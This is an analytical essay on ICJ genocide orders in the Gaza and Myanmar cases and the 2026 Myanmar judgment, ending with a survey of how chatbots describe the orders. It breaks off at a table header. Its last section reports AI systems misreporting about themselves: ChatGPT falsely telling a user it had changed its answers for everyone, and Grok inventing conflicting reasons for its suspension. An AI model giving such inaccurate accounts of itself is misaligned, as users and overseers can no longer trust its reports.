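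Ukraine's separate genocide case against Russia is an example. Ukraine claimed that the Genocide Convention gave it a right not to suffer a military intervention based on a false accusation of genocide. In 2022 the court found that right plausible. In February 2024 it found, by twelve votes to four, that the right did not exist. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, described the 2024 finding to a panel recorded in *Reflections on the South Africa v. Israel Case* (2024), from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). The Gaza case raised no comparable doubt about the law, because South Africa and Israel broadly agreed on what genocide is.

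Scholars still disagree because the court has never announced that it changed the test. It still writes that it need only find rights plausible, while also examining evidence. In 2011 Judge Abdul Koroma complained that he could not tell whether an applicant had to show plausible rights, plausible facts or both. Another judge, Antônio Cançado Trindade, remarked that "each one feels free to interpret" the test, a remark that Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an 'Unfortunate Invention'* (2024) takes as its starting point. According to the abstract of *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026), the court "seemed to suggest" in the Myanmar and Gaza cases that the claims of genocide were plausible, but it remains uncertain "how or even whether" an applicant must show a plausible breach.

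### The case for the rights reading

The text of the order is the best argument for the rights reading. In paragraphs 30 and 62 the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether Israel had breached the Convention, and in paragraph 36 it said that it "need only decide whether the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible. Because the court said three times what it was leaving undecided, a reader needs a good reason to conclude that it decided something close to it between those passages.

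One can object that none of these paragraphs quite excludes the claim reading, because a court could find a breach plausible while refusing to ascertain or establish one. Paragraph 36 is the most useful of the three for the rights reading because it is about plausibility itself.

Four judges later described the finding in the same way. In a joint declaration attached to the order of 28 March 2024, Judges Xue, Brant, Gómez Robledo and Tladi recalled that the court had found "some of the rights claimed by South Africa" plausible (International Court of Justice, 2024). They did not call South Africa's claim itself plausible, although the court said in the order that famine was setting in.

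Donoghue's interview and the usual formula in the court's earlier decisions also support the rights reading. UK Lawyers for Israel relied on both and endorsed Rozenberg's explanation that the court must find the asserted rights plausible but need not find their infringement plausible. That explanation describes *Belgium v. Senegal* correctly but fits the 2017 terrorism-financing order badly, because the judges in that case refused to protect rights that nobody doubted.

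### The case for the claim reading

Supporters of the claim reading note that the judges reviewed the war's toll and Israeli officials' statements before paragraph 54, and rested their finding on these "facts and circumstances". The number of people killed in Gaza is relevant to whether someone may be violating the Convention's protection of Palestinians as a group, but not to whether that protection exists. These supporters conclude that the judges must have been assessing the accusation, even if they described their conclusion in terms of rights.

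Milanovic made this argument to the BIICL panel two weeks after the order. He said the core question was the factual one of whether South Africa could plausibly argue that Israel was committing genocide. By "plausible", he said, the court meant "some low level of possibility", more than a mere allegation but well short of likely. He thought the very high civilian casualties and the officials' statements together met this standard, and that without the statements the court might have ordered nothing. On this account, the claim reading is true but rather modest. Milanovic expected any conflict between ethnic or religious groups with many civilian deaths to pass the test easily.

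Fernández Arribas (2024), in *The ICJ Order on Provisional Measures of January 2024*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the court's decisions. In her view, the judges examined intent openly in the 2017 terrorism-financing case and implicitly in the Myanmar case, and the January 2024 Gaza order confirmed the practice. She pointed out that before listing the evidence about Gaza, the judges quoted the rule that a perpetrator must intend to destroy a substantial part of the group. They had not quoted it at that point in the 2020 Myanmar order.

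Israel's argument also supports the claim reading, though less than that reading's supporters sometimes suppose. Israel told the judges that merely declaring the rights plausible was "insufficient", as the International Court of Justice recorded in paragraph 39. If the judges accepted that submission, then in finding the rights plausible they also found a breach possible. The paragraph only records the submission, however, so it shows that Israel asked for a test of the claim but not whether the court applied one.

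The two sides have in effect swapped positions since the hearing. A state facing an emergency order wants a test that is hard to pass, so Israel argued that the court should look at the claim, as Myanmar had in 2019. In *Professor William Schabas's Full Transcript in Myanmar's defense in genocide trial*, Schabas told the judges that The Gambia had misunderstood the standard by relying on a mere "possible interpretation" of the Convention. Once the court has made its order, the same state prefers to describe the test as easy, because passing an easy test is weak evidence about its conduct. South Africa, which had the opposite incentives, had covered both possibilities at the hearing by asserting both plausible rights and a plausible claim.

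The weak point of the claim reading is that the judges never said what they thought the facts showed. They may have thought that genocide was possible, or only that people protected by the Convention were in enough danger for their rights under it to need safeguarding, whatever Israel intended. The judges may also have disagreed with one another. Milanovic suspected a disagreement about whether Israel was plausibly acting with genocidal intent, because the court found "at least some of the rights" plausible, a phrase he had not seen in any earlier order of this kind.

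Paola Gaeta of the Geneva Graduate Institute described a possible compromise to the same BIICL panel. South Africa wanted the judges to halt the whole military operation, which would have required them to consider whether the war itself was plausibly genocidal. They did not order a halt. Gaeta argued that the measures they did order were directed at the risk that individual soldiers or officials would commit or incite genocide. If she is right, the judges may have thought some of South Africa's accusations plausible without taking a view on the largest, that the war itself was genocidal.

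### What the judges wrote about intent

The court's judges can attach their own opinions to an order. These opinions are not statements by the court, but they are the best evidence of how individual judges understood what they had voted for.

Claus Kress, Myanmar's appointee, believed that the court did test the plausibility of intent in 2020, though very lightly. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (2020), he wrote that it had applied "a low plausibility standard" to genocidal intent and had not come close to examining the question in detail. He borrowed a distinction from Abraham, saying the judges had asked whether the case on intent was not a bad one, which is an easier test to meet than whether it was a good one. Even so, he hesitated before accepting that The Gambia had met this standard. He stressed that the finding "in no way whatsoever prejudges the merits".

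Xue Hanqin, then the court's vice-president, expressed "serious reservations" about whether the Myanmar case passed any such test in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Xue* (Xue, 2020). She accepted that the court need not determine intent at that stage, but she wanted the applicant to show at least a pattern of conduct that might count as genocidal. She thought the evidence showed long ill-treatment of ethnic minorities rather than genocide. She still voted for every measure because UN investigators had reported serious violations, Myanmar had admitted that its forces might have used excessive force, and the Rohingya remained vulnerable. The judges therefore voted unanimously for the measures in 2020 without all agreeing that genocide was plausible.

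Völkerrechtsblog mistakenly attributes Xue's doubts about the Myanmar case to the Gaza case. In her Gaza declaration of January 2024, Xue (2024) supports South Africa's standing to sue on behalf of the Palestinians and agrees that the measures were warranted.

In the Gaza case, Judge Georg Nolte gave the fullest account of intent. In *Declaration of Judge Nolte* (2024), he conceded that the court's decisions were "not entirely clear" about what plausibility involves, but he considered plausible intent "indispensable" in a genocide case. He thought the 2020 Myanmar order confirmed this. He argued that the judges had refused to *determine* intent in that order but had relied on UN reports that examined it at length and found that the factors pointing to it were present. South Africa had nothing comparable, and Nolte was not persuaded that it had plausibly shown genocidal intent behind the military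 operation as such.

He also faulted South Africa for not addressing Israel's stated aims of destroying Hamas and freeing the hostages, its calls for civilians to evacuate, its orders not to target them, and the aid it had let in. He thought these made it at least plausible that the operation was not genocidal. But a benign explanation and a genocidal one can both be plausible, so this does not settle the matter, and his point about the gap in the evidence is stronger.

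Nolte voted for all six measures anyway, mainly because senior officials had used dehumanising language about Palestinians as a group and soldiers had echoed it. He thought this language created a real risk that Israel would fail to prevent and punish incitement, and that it might contribute to a serious risk of other genocidal acts. For the measure on humanitarian aid, he also relied on UN agencies' reports of desperate shortages. His declaration disproves the claim that all the judges in the majority found it plausible that Israel was waging a genocidal war, because he wrote that he did not find this plausible.

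In *Declaration of Judge Bhandari* (2024), Bhandari said that the court was deciding only whether rights under the Convention were plausible, not whether genocidal intent existed. He said that the scale of the campaign and the resulting death, destruction and need were "by themselves capable of supporting a plausibility finding" about those rights. This doesn't fit the LiveLaw headline. It also doesn't fit the purely abstract reading, because Bhandari thought the judges had to take the destruction into account.

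Aharon Barak, Israel's appointee, accepted that proof of intent could be weaker at this stage than at the merits stage. But in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak* (Barak, 2024), he insisted on at least enough proof "to make a claim of genocide plausible", and he complained that the court had found the Palestinians' right plausible on "scant evidence". Scant evidence would not have been a fault if the court had been discussing abstract law. Yet Barak also strongly disagreed with the court's approach to plausibility, which suggests that he did not think his colleagues had applied the test he wanted.

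Nolte and Barak would have required plausible intent and Bhandari would not, but the order adopts neither view. The drafters may well have left the question open on purpose, since two judges who disagreed about intent could then support the same text.

### What a former president's interview can settle

Donoghue presided over the hearing and the decision and knew what the judges had discussed, so few people are better placed to say what the court meant to decide. She was also answering a direct question about the disputed phrase, and her answer agrees with the wording of paragraphs 36 and 54.

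Donoghue was still one judge among seventeen, and she made her remarks on television after she had left the court. The order belongs to the whole court, and a retired president has no power to amend or interpret it on the court's behalf. Five judges attached opinions to the January 2024 order, but Donoghue did not, so her remarks are not part of the record of the case. UK Lawyers for Israel ended its account of the affair by quoting a medieval chief justice who warned lawyers not to gloss a statute, because "we know better than you; we made it". But Nolte and Bhandari also made the January order, and they described the role of intent differently.

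The interview therefore settles less than UK Lawyers for Israel claimed. There is now no good basis for stating as fact that the court *decided* that the accusation of genocide was plausible, since the text contains no such finding and the president at the time has said that the court did not decide this. The interview leaves open whether the court's use of the facts implied such a view and how many judges privately held it, because a court can decline to decide a question even when most of its members have an opinion on it.

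### A scale of wordings

The scale below grades statements about the January 2024 order. The sample sentences are illustrations, not quotations.

| Grade | Sample sentence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "The court found that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to be protected from genocide, and that this right was at real and imminent risk of irreparable harm." | Follows the order on both rights and risk |
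| Disputed | "The court found a plausible risk of genocide." "The court found that South Africa had a plausible case." | Lawyers defend both as summaries, but the court used neither |
| Overstated | "The court found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide." | Presents an inference from the order as a finding |
| False | "The court found that Israel was committing genocide." | The court left that question to the merits stage |
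| Understated | "The court found only an abstract right." "The court rejected the accusation of genocide." | The first omits the facts, the risk and the binding measures; the second invents a ruling |

The two disputed wordings have different faults. "Plausible risk of genocide" combines two separate findings. The court called the *rights* plausible and the *risk* real and imminent, so the phrase understates how serious the risk was and overstates what was at risk. "Plausible case" is ambiguous. A lawyer may mean that the case deserves a hearing, and the court did refuse Israel's request to remove the case from its list, but many other readers will take it to mean that Israel may well be guilty. "Plausible case of genocide" is harder to defend than "plausible case" alone, because Donoghue explicitly rejected it.

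"The court found genocide plausible" directly contradicts her account, but some lawyers defend it as an inference. They reason that the Convention's protection of Palestinians was never in doubt, so the judges could only have needed the facts to assess whether Israel might be violating it, and after that assessment they ordered measures. The argument is reasonable, and Kress's account of the 2020 order gives it some support. But it infers what the judges must have thought, and Nolte's declaration shows that he voted for the measures without accepting that view of the military operation. A speaker can make the wording accurate by saying whose view it is, as in "some scholars argue that the court implicitly treated the accusation as plausible".

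Understatements can also start from a respectable source. Barak opened his opinion by writing that the court had "rejected South Africa's main contention". The judges had declined to order an immediate halt to Israel's military operations, the request with which Barak began, but a reader who saw only that clause could conclude that they had cleared Israel of genocide.

The same grades fit the 2020 order, with Myanmar in place of Israel and Rohingya in place of Palestinians. Since 19 November 2026, however, "the court found that Myanmar committed genocide" has been true of the 2026 judgment, though it is still false of the 2020 order. An answer about Myanmar therefore has to specify which decision it refers to.

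## What must be proved before the court finds genocide?

A state that accuses another of genocide has to prove that someone committed at least one of the acts listed in Article II of the Genocide Convention, that they meant to destroy a protected group or a substantial part of it, and that the accused state is legally responsible for those acts. The judges must be fully convinced of all three. The court required far less in January 2020, when it called the Rohingya's rights plausible, and almost seven years passed before a majority held that The Gambia had met the higher standard.

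### Fully conclusive evidence

In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. It repeated the requirement in paragraph 80 of the 2026 judgment, although one of its members, Hilary Charlesworth, had invited it to change its approach. In the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic considers this standard practically the same as proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". He thinks the court has avoided that phrase because it is associated with criminal trials.

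Intent is usually the hardest part to prove, because governments seldom write down a plan to destroy a people. Without a written plan, the judges can infer intent from a pattern of conduct, but only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) points out that Bosnia met this test only for the Srebrenica massacre, and that neither side met it in the 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published between the Myanmar hearings and the judgment, argues that the two requirements were designed to make findings of genocide rare.

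Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it need not be the perpetrators' only intent. Suppose soldiers attack a village that shelters rebels and kill everyone in it, infants included. They may want to defeat the rebels and also to destroy the villagers' ethnic group, so proving the first aim does not disprove the second. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges in the Myanmar case accepted this distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He argues that courts should test any rival explanation by asking whether the evidence supports it and whether it excludes genocidal intent.

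The accused state does not have to prove its innocence. Myanmar complained that The Gambia was trying to make it do so by pointing to signs of genocidal intent and faulting Myanmar for not explaining them. A Just Security article on the burden of proof answered that extreme brutality and sexual violence are simply evidence. Myanmar could offer another explanation for them or stay silent and run a higher risk of losing, but the burden of proof remained with The Gambia.

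### Plausibility and proof compared

The Myanmar case is the only one in which the court has applied the plausibility test to an accusation of genocide and later ruled on that accusation, so it allows a direct comparison.

| | 2020 order | 2026 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the rights The Gambia wants protected at least plausible? | Did Myanmar commit genocide? |
| Evidence | Mainly UN reports and resolutions, plus Myanmar's own concessions | UN reports, witnesses, written statements and other material, each weighed for reliability |
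| Argument | Innocent explanations can remain open | The judges must reject every reasonable explanation that excludes genocidal intent |
| Time since the application | About ten weeks | Seven years |
| Effect | Temporary duties, with no ruling on whether Myanmar broke the Convention | A final ruling that it did, and a duty to make amends |

In 2020 the court used three paragraphs to review the facts that made the rights plausible. According to the contents list published with it, the court's 2026 judgment has 151 paragraphs on the factual evidence and another 54 on questions of proof, such as how far to trust a witness statement or an investigator's report.

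The judges also treated the same source differently in 2020 and 2026. In 2020 they relied on a UN fact-finding mission that had reported only what it had "reasonable grounds" to conclude. In 2026, according to Milanovic's EJIL: Talk! post, they said that some caution was needed because the mission had used a lower standard of proof. They still relied on the mission because they found its methods rigorous and considered it, on the whole, more credible than similar sources they had used in earlier cases. They gave considerable weight to the reports of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

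### What the court found in 2026

The Gambia alleged four of the five kinds of genocidal act, and the court found three: killing Rohingya, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births among them. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the court did not find enough evidence that Myanmar had imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group physically.

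The judges examined attacks on three villages in detail (Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu) and on seven other places more briefly. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they found that roughly 10,000 people had been killed, more than 700,000 had fled, and some 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. Green's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* quotes the court's finding that the forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing". The court also found that the authorities had built on the ruins and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle there.

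The definition of genocide concerns what the perpetrators intended, not how much of the group they destroyed. DeHahn reports that the dead made up 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in Myanmar, but the court held that Myanmar's forces meant to destroy the Rohingya of northern Rakhine State, who were a substantial part of the whole group. It said that "there is no requirement of a minimum number of victims", as Mark Kersten notes in Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026). Myanmar had argued that a genocidal army would have killed the Rohingya who survived. The judges answered that an army can have genocidal intent without taking every opportunity to kill.

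### How the judges inferred intent

The court had no document or order announcing a plan to destroy the Rohingya, so it relied on circumstantial evidence, which it sorted into four groups:

- the context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the forcible displacement of the Rohingya;
- selective targeting, such as burning Rohingya villages while leaving neighbouring ones untouched;
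- attacks on what the judges called the foundations of the group, meaning sexual violence and violence against children;
- the scale of the campaign and how systematic it was.

The judges then considered whether anything other than genocidal intent could explain the conduct. Myanmar said it had been fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an insurgent group that had attacked police and army posts. The court accepted that those attacks took place, but it found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Marieke de Hoon, a professor of international criminal law at the University of Amsterdam, told The Straits Times that the judges thought military aims alone could not explain the sexual violence or the attacks on women and children.

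The majority therefore had to decide whether Myanmar's war against the insurgents explained what its soldiers did to people who were not insurgents. It concluded that the war did not explain this, and it could do so without deciding that Myanmar had invented the war. Nine judges were "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the ruling unfair the next day, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

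### Myanmar's other breaches

The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the vote most reports quote, and they voted separately on its other duties. They held, also by nine to six, that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces in the attacks. Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, adds that the court thought Myanmar knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The judges held by eleven votes to four that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by fourteen to one that it had not passed the laws the Convention requires. Some of the judges who did not think Myanmar had committed genocide therefore still found that it had breached the Convention.

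Besides investigating suspects and letting displaced Rohingya return, Myanmar must now change its laws and give back or replace the property the Rohingya lost. It owes compensation where that is not enough.

In paragraphs 627 to 645, the court held that Myanmar had breached the order of January 2020. It examined three of the order's four measures, which covered preventing genocide, restraining the armed forces and preserving evidence. This breach is a separate wrong from the genocide. The killings took place before The Gambia sued, so they could not have violated the later order. Myanmar would have been bound by that order even if it had won on genocide.

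### Has the court loosened the test?

Six judges signed a joint dissent: Julia Sebutinde, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress. They did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. As Milanovic summarises the dissent in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they objected that the majority repeated the strict test from the Bosnian and Croatian cases but applied it much more loosely. In their view, even if The Gambia had proved every fact in the evidence, genocidal intent would not be the only reasonable inference.

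Forcible displacement shows the difference most clearly. The majority listed it among the circumstances pointing to an intent to destroy. The dissenters thought a wish to drive the Rohingya out could reasonably explain the campaign, and was therefore a reason not to infer genocide. Driving a people from its land is often called ethnic cleansing, and it can be a crime against humanity without being genocide. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the court's approach makes these crimes hard to tell apart, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections.

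Green, defending the result, argues that a policy of expulsion would not explain the killing of people who were already fleeing. The point is good but not conclusive, since an army might shoot at refugees so that the survivors never dare to come back. The majority's case is stronger when all the evidence is taken together, because expulsion becomes a less convincing explanation as the murdered infants and the mass rapes are added to the shooting on the roads. The dissenters would reply that collective punishment, their other explanation, explains much of that cruelty.

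In the first part of his longer EJIL: Talk! post, Milanovic himself thinks the court left the definition of genocidal intent essentially unchanged, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening", and kept both the high standard of proof and the strict rule on inference. But he finds its assessment of the evidence "substantially more flexible" than before, and concedes that the dissenters are partly right to say so. He still considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, though he does not say that he would have decided the case the same way.

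The change may be partly due to the evidence available. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the court could rely on the judgments of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and it had good reason to stay consistent with them. It had no comparable set of convictions for Myanmar and relied mainly on UN investigators. The judges had to draw more of the inferences themselves, so it is difficult to say whether they lowered the standard or only had to assess the evidence differently.

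Milanovic identifies one clear departure from earlier rulings, on the duty to prevent genocide. In 2007 the court held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. In a reaction quoted by The Straits Times, Andrew Tucker reads the new judgment as allowing a breach without a finding that genocide occurred. Tucker directs Thinc, a think tank funded by pro-Israeli groups.

### Orders that did not predict the outcome

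Three earlier requests for provisional measures under the Genocide Convention succeeded and led to very different results.

In March 1993, Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which Serbia later replaced in the case. On 8 April the court ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, and it reaffirmed the order that September. The plausibility test did not yet exist. The court spoke of a grave risk of acts of genocide, which is stronger language than it used for its own findings in the 2020 and January 2024 orders. Yet in 2007 it held, by thirteen votes to two, that Serbia had not committed genocide. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that Bosnia had not proved Serbia was legally responsible for their acts. It also found that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre, had failed to punish those responsible,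 and had breached the 1993 orders.

Ukraine went to the court two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, complaining that Russia had used a false accusation of genocide as a pretext for war. In March the court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations. In February 2024, before the merits stage, the court held that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims that the invasion, and Russia's recognition of two breakaway regions, had violated the Convention. This left only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in the east of the country.

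The Gambia obtained its order in 2020 and won in 2026, but the order was still a poor guide to how individual judges would vote. Seven of the seventeen judges who unanimously approved the measures in 2020 also took part in the final judgment. Two of them, Yuji Iwasawa and Navi Pillay, found that Myanmar had committed genocide. The other five, Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Kress, dissented. Their dissents were consistent with their votes in 2020. They had thought the Rohingya needed protection, and after seven years of evidence they still did not think The Gambia had proved genocide.

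Three cases are too few to calculate odds from, and they differ in what the applicant had to prove. Ukraine's claim failed on the law, Bosnia's main claim failed because Bosnia could not show that the killers acted for Serbia, and The Gambia's depended on proving intent. The Gaza case could in principle fail on any of these points, although Israel can hardly deny responsibility for its own army.

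### What the judgment means for the Gaza case

The 2026 judgment does not bind Israel or decide what Israel did or intended in Gaza. But South Africa can cite the judgment's legal reasoning, which the court will probably want to follow in later cases.

Most experts who have commented think this reasoning helps South Africa. Yuval Shany, an Israeli legal scholar and one of the critics quoted above, told The Straits Times that the ruling "gives South Africa more avenues to argue for genocide", because the court considered the scale of the acts and the history of persecution as well as the pattern of conduct. De Hoon said the court had rejected the argument that a military objective rules out genocidal intent. Tucker, who dislikes the judgment, agrees it will be influential and calls it "a template". He warns that it lowers the threshold for Western armies fighting terrorism.

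Kersten goes further in his post for Justice in Conflict. He expects the court to treat Israel's claim that it is fighting in self-defence as almost certainly "legally irrelevant". That is too strong, because the judges tested Myanmar's claim about insurgents against the evidence before rejecting it. Israel can still argue that its war against Hamas explains the deaths and destruction in Gaza without any intent to destroy the Palestinians, and South Africa will have to show that it does not.

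The facts may make genocidal intent harder for South Africa to prove than it was for The Gambia. Most of the Rohingya victims were under the control of Myanmar's forces when they died, so the soldiers could not plausibly claim to have been aiming at a military target. Milanovic notes that in Gaza the fighting itself caused most of the deaths. The court removed one possible defence in the Myanmar case by confirming that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war permitted it. Whether an army respected those laws may still matter as evidence of its intent, and the two sides will presumably argue hard over that.

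Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks the judgment makes the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but may, for political reasons, make the court more cautious in deciding it. The court is unlikely to hear the Gaza case before late 2029, and some of its judges may have changed by then. The five permanent members who dissented have terms ending in 2027 or 2030 and would need re-election to stay.

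## What have language models said about these orders?

In published answers, language models rarely claim that the January 2024 order found Israel guilty of genocide. Much more often they say that the court found a "plausible risk of genocide", which is a disputed wording on the scale given earlier, or that it found the claim of genocide plausible, which is an overstatement. Some answers understate the order, including one that says the court rejected South Africa's accusation. No published study counts how often models misdescribe the orders. The evidence consists of transcripts users have posted, news reports about one chatbot, and a website where visitors put the same question to several models at once.

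### ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025

The earliest exchange took place in the days after the January 2024 order, when a writer for Fair Observer, a nonprofit opinion site, asked ChatGPT what the court's finding of plausibility meant in practice and in law. The question already contained the shorthand in two quotations. Human Rights Watch had written that the court found "a plausible risk of genocide", and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had written that the court ruled South Africa's claim of genocide "indeed plausible".

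ChatGPT repeated both wordings. The first is disputed because it merges the court's finding that the rights were plausible with its finding that the risk was real and imminent. The second is overstated, and ChatGPT took it almost word for word from the question. ChatGPT also defined a plausible claim as one that is "not frivolous or vexatious", a definition that is not in the order. It was right to describe the measures as binding, to note that the court had not told Israel to halt its campaign, and to leave the question of genocide open. Because the user supplied the shorthand, the exchange is better evidence that ChatGPT accepted a mistaken premise than of how it would have answered a neutral question.

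Clay Claiborne (2025), in *ChatGPT*, asked a shorter question on 22 July 2025, "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" His blog post contains fragments such as "Wikipedia+15", apparently left over from ChatGPT's source links, which suggests that he pasted the answer directly. ChatGPT wrote that the court had issued binding measures and found that certain acts "appear capable of falling within the Genocide Convention". This is close to paragraph 30 of the order but omits that South Africa *alleged* these acts, so a remark about jurisdiction reads like one about what Israel did.

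The same answer ended by listing "preliminary ICJ findings" among the grounds for a case that Israel's actions were "consistent with genocide", which is an overstatement. It also understated the order by leaving out the risk of irreparable harm. It mentioned neither the March nor the May 2024 order, though both were more than a year old by then.

In *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*, an article for The Algemeiner, Pomerantz reports asking ChatGPT the same question some time after May 2025. It gave a briefer description, "provisional measures based on a plausible risk of genocide", which is disputed for the same reason as before. Pomerantz, who was campaigning on Israel's behalf and shortened some of ChatGPT's replies, then asked a series of leading questions about the reliability of casualty figures from Gaza. Finally, he asked what ChatGPT would tell other users.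 The new answer called claims of genocide "more likely to be untrue than true" and did not mention the court, so it understated the orders by omitting them. ChatGPT also assured Pomerantz that it had updated its approach for everyone, but a single chat does not do that, and he conceded that one person's effort would probably not last.

*ChatGPT's Opinion on Israel and Genocide* (2025), a September blog post, reproduces an answer in which ChatGPT listed "even the International Court of Justice" among the bodies that see "a plausible case that Israel's actions in Gaza amount to genocide". The phrase "plausible case" would be disputed on its own, but ChatGPT overstated the court's view by specifying that the case was one of genocide by Israel. It described the risk more accurately, presenting the order as a sign that the court took the danger seriously. It dated the order to "January" without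 giving a year, though twenty months had passed, and its death toll of over 30,000 was also long out of date.

### Grok's suspension in August 2025

On 11 August 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' questions on the site. X restored the account within 20 minutes, according to Middle East Eye's *Musk's AI chatbot briefly suspended 'for saying Israel is committing genocide'*. Grok then told users that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and it cited the ICJ in support.

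Grok's account of what the court had decided changed from reply to reply. PC Gamer quoted a post in which Grok called the genocide accusation "substantiated by ICJ findings". The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) includes another, which cited "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide". Middle East Eye found that Grok described a genocide "backed by ICJ rulings" in most replies, but wrote in some that Israel was "not committing a genocide". Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) describes a revised answer, in which Grok wrote that the court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide but that intent was unproven. The Saudi newspaper Okaz printed a longer Arabic version of that answer with the same two points.

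These replies, posted within about two days, fall into three different grades of the scale. "Substantiated by ICJ findings" and "backed by ICJ rulings" are false, because a ruling can substantiate an accusation of genocide only by finding that genocide took place, and the court's orders made no such finding. "Plausible genocide" is overstated, and "plausible risk" is disputed. Some users suspected that xAI had reprogrammed Grok between the replies. Grok denied it, but the denial is weak evidence because Grok also gave several incompatible explanations for the suspension.

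Grok's explanations for its suspension included a technical fault, X's rules on hateful conduct and a campaign of mass complaints. Its replies to a reporter from AFP, whose article the Taipei Times (2025) carried, described a July update that had supposedly loosened its filters and accused Musk and xAI of censorship. X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was probably right that Grok didn't know, because a chatbot produces a plausible reason whether or not it has any record of the event. The quotations are good evidence of how Grok described the court, but they do not establish why X suspended it.

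### Many models answering the same question

More comparable answers come from *AI Roundtable*, a free website run by the company Opper. *Show HN* (felix089, 2026) announced the site on 24 March 2026. Visitors write a question and choose which models answer it. In a poll, each model answers once. In a debate, the models also receive one another's answers and can change their votes. According to *Show HN*, the models get no system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's maker normally adds, so their answers may differ from those they give inside a commercial chatbot. The sessions are undated but must be later than the launch.

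The largest poll on Gaza is Opper's *Does Israels conduct in Gaza constitute a Genocide?*, in which 22 of 35 votes went to "No". Only seven of the first twenty models on the page described the January 2024 order, and none of them wrote that the court had found genocide. GPT-5.2 accurately distinguished "findings of plausibility/urgency" from a determination of genocide, but left unclear what was plausible. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the court "called for" prevention, which makes a binding order sound like an appeal. Of the seven, only Kimi K2.5 mentioned irreparable harm, but it described a risk to the Palestinian group, while the court had described a risk to the group's rights.

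GPT-5.1 made the largest overstatement in that group, writing that the court had found "a plausible risk that Israel is committing genocide". The risk in the order concerns harm that could occur before the final judgment, but GPT-5.1 presented it as the likelihood that Israel was already committing genocide.

In one debate, Opper's *Is Israel genociding in gaza*, the models disagreed about what the order meant. GPT-5.4 wrote that the court had found the claim under the Convention "sufficiently plausible to justify provisional measures". Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that this rested on "a common misinterpretation", and that the court had found only a "plausible right" to protection under the Convention. Gemini's reply gives the rights reading and is among the most accurate descriptions in these transcripts, although it omits the risk. So at least one model can make the distinction that Donoghue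 made on television, even if only when correcting another model's answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 overstated the Gaza order in Opper's *What Israel did in Gaza is a genocide*. It wrote that the court "found genocide to be *plausible*" and that this threshold "itself requires evidence of intent". Judges Nolte and Barak thought the threshold should require such evidence, but the order does not adopt their view. GLM 5, a Chinese model, also overstated the order in Opper's *Is Israel committing a genocide in Palestine?*, where it referred to a "finding of 'plausible' genocide" even though it voted that Israel was not committing genocide.

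Grok 4.1 Fast understated the orders most plainly. In Opper's *Is Israel committing genocide?* it claimed that the court's orders to prevent genocide "explicitly reject South Africa's claim of it occurring". The court did not reject that claim. In the debate with Gemini and GPT-5.4, Grok wrote that the court had "upheld Israel's self-defense", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the order "explicitly preserved" Israel's right to self-defence. The order contains no ruling on self-defence.

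Models on both sides also stated as fact whether Israel had complied with the orders, though the court has made no finding on this. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that Israel "complies with orders", while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the same session that Israel had "largely ignored" them.

### The same model with different wordings

The sessions also show that a single answer is weak evidence about a model. In Opper's *Is Israel's war against Palestine a genocide?*, Claude Opus 4.8 voted "No" but wrote of a "plausible risk of genocide". In Opper's *Is Israel committing a genocide in Gaza*, it switched from "No" to "Yes" after seeing the other models' answers, and wrote that the court had found the claim of genocide plausible. Opper's *Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?* provides further comparisons. The grades in the table cover only what the models wrote about the court.

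| Model | Session | Vote | What the court found, according to the model | Grade |
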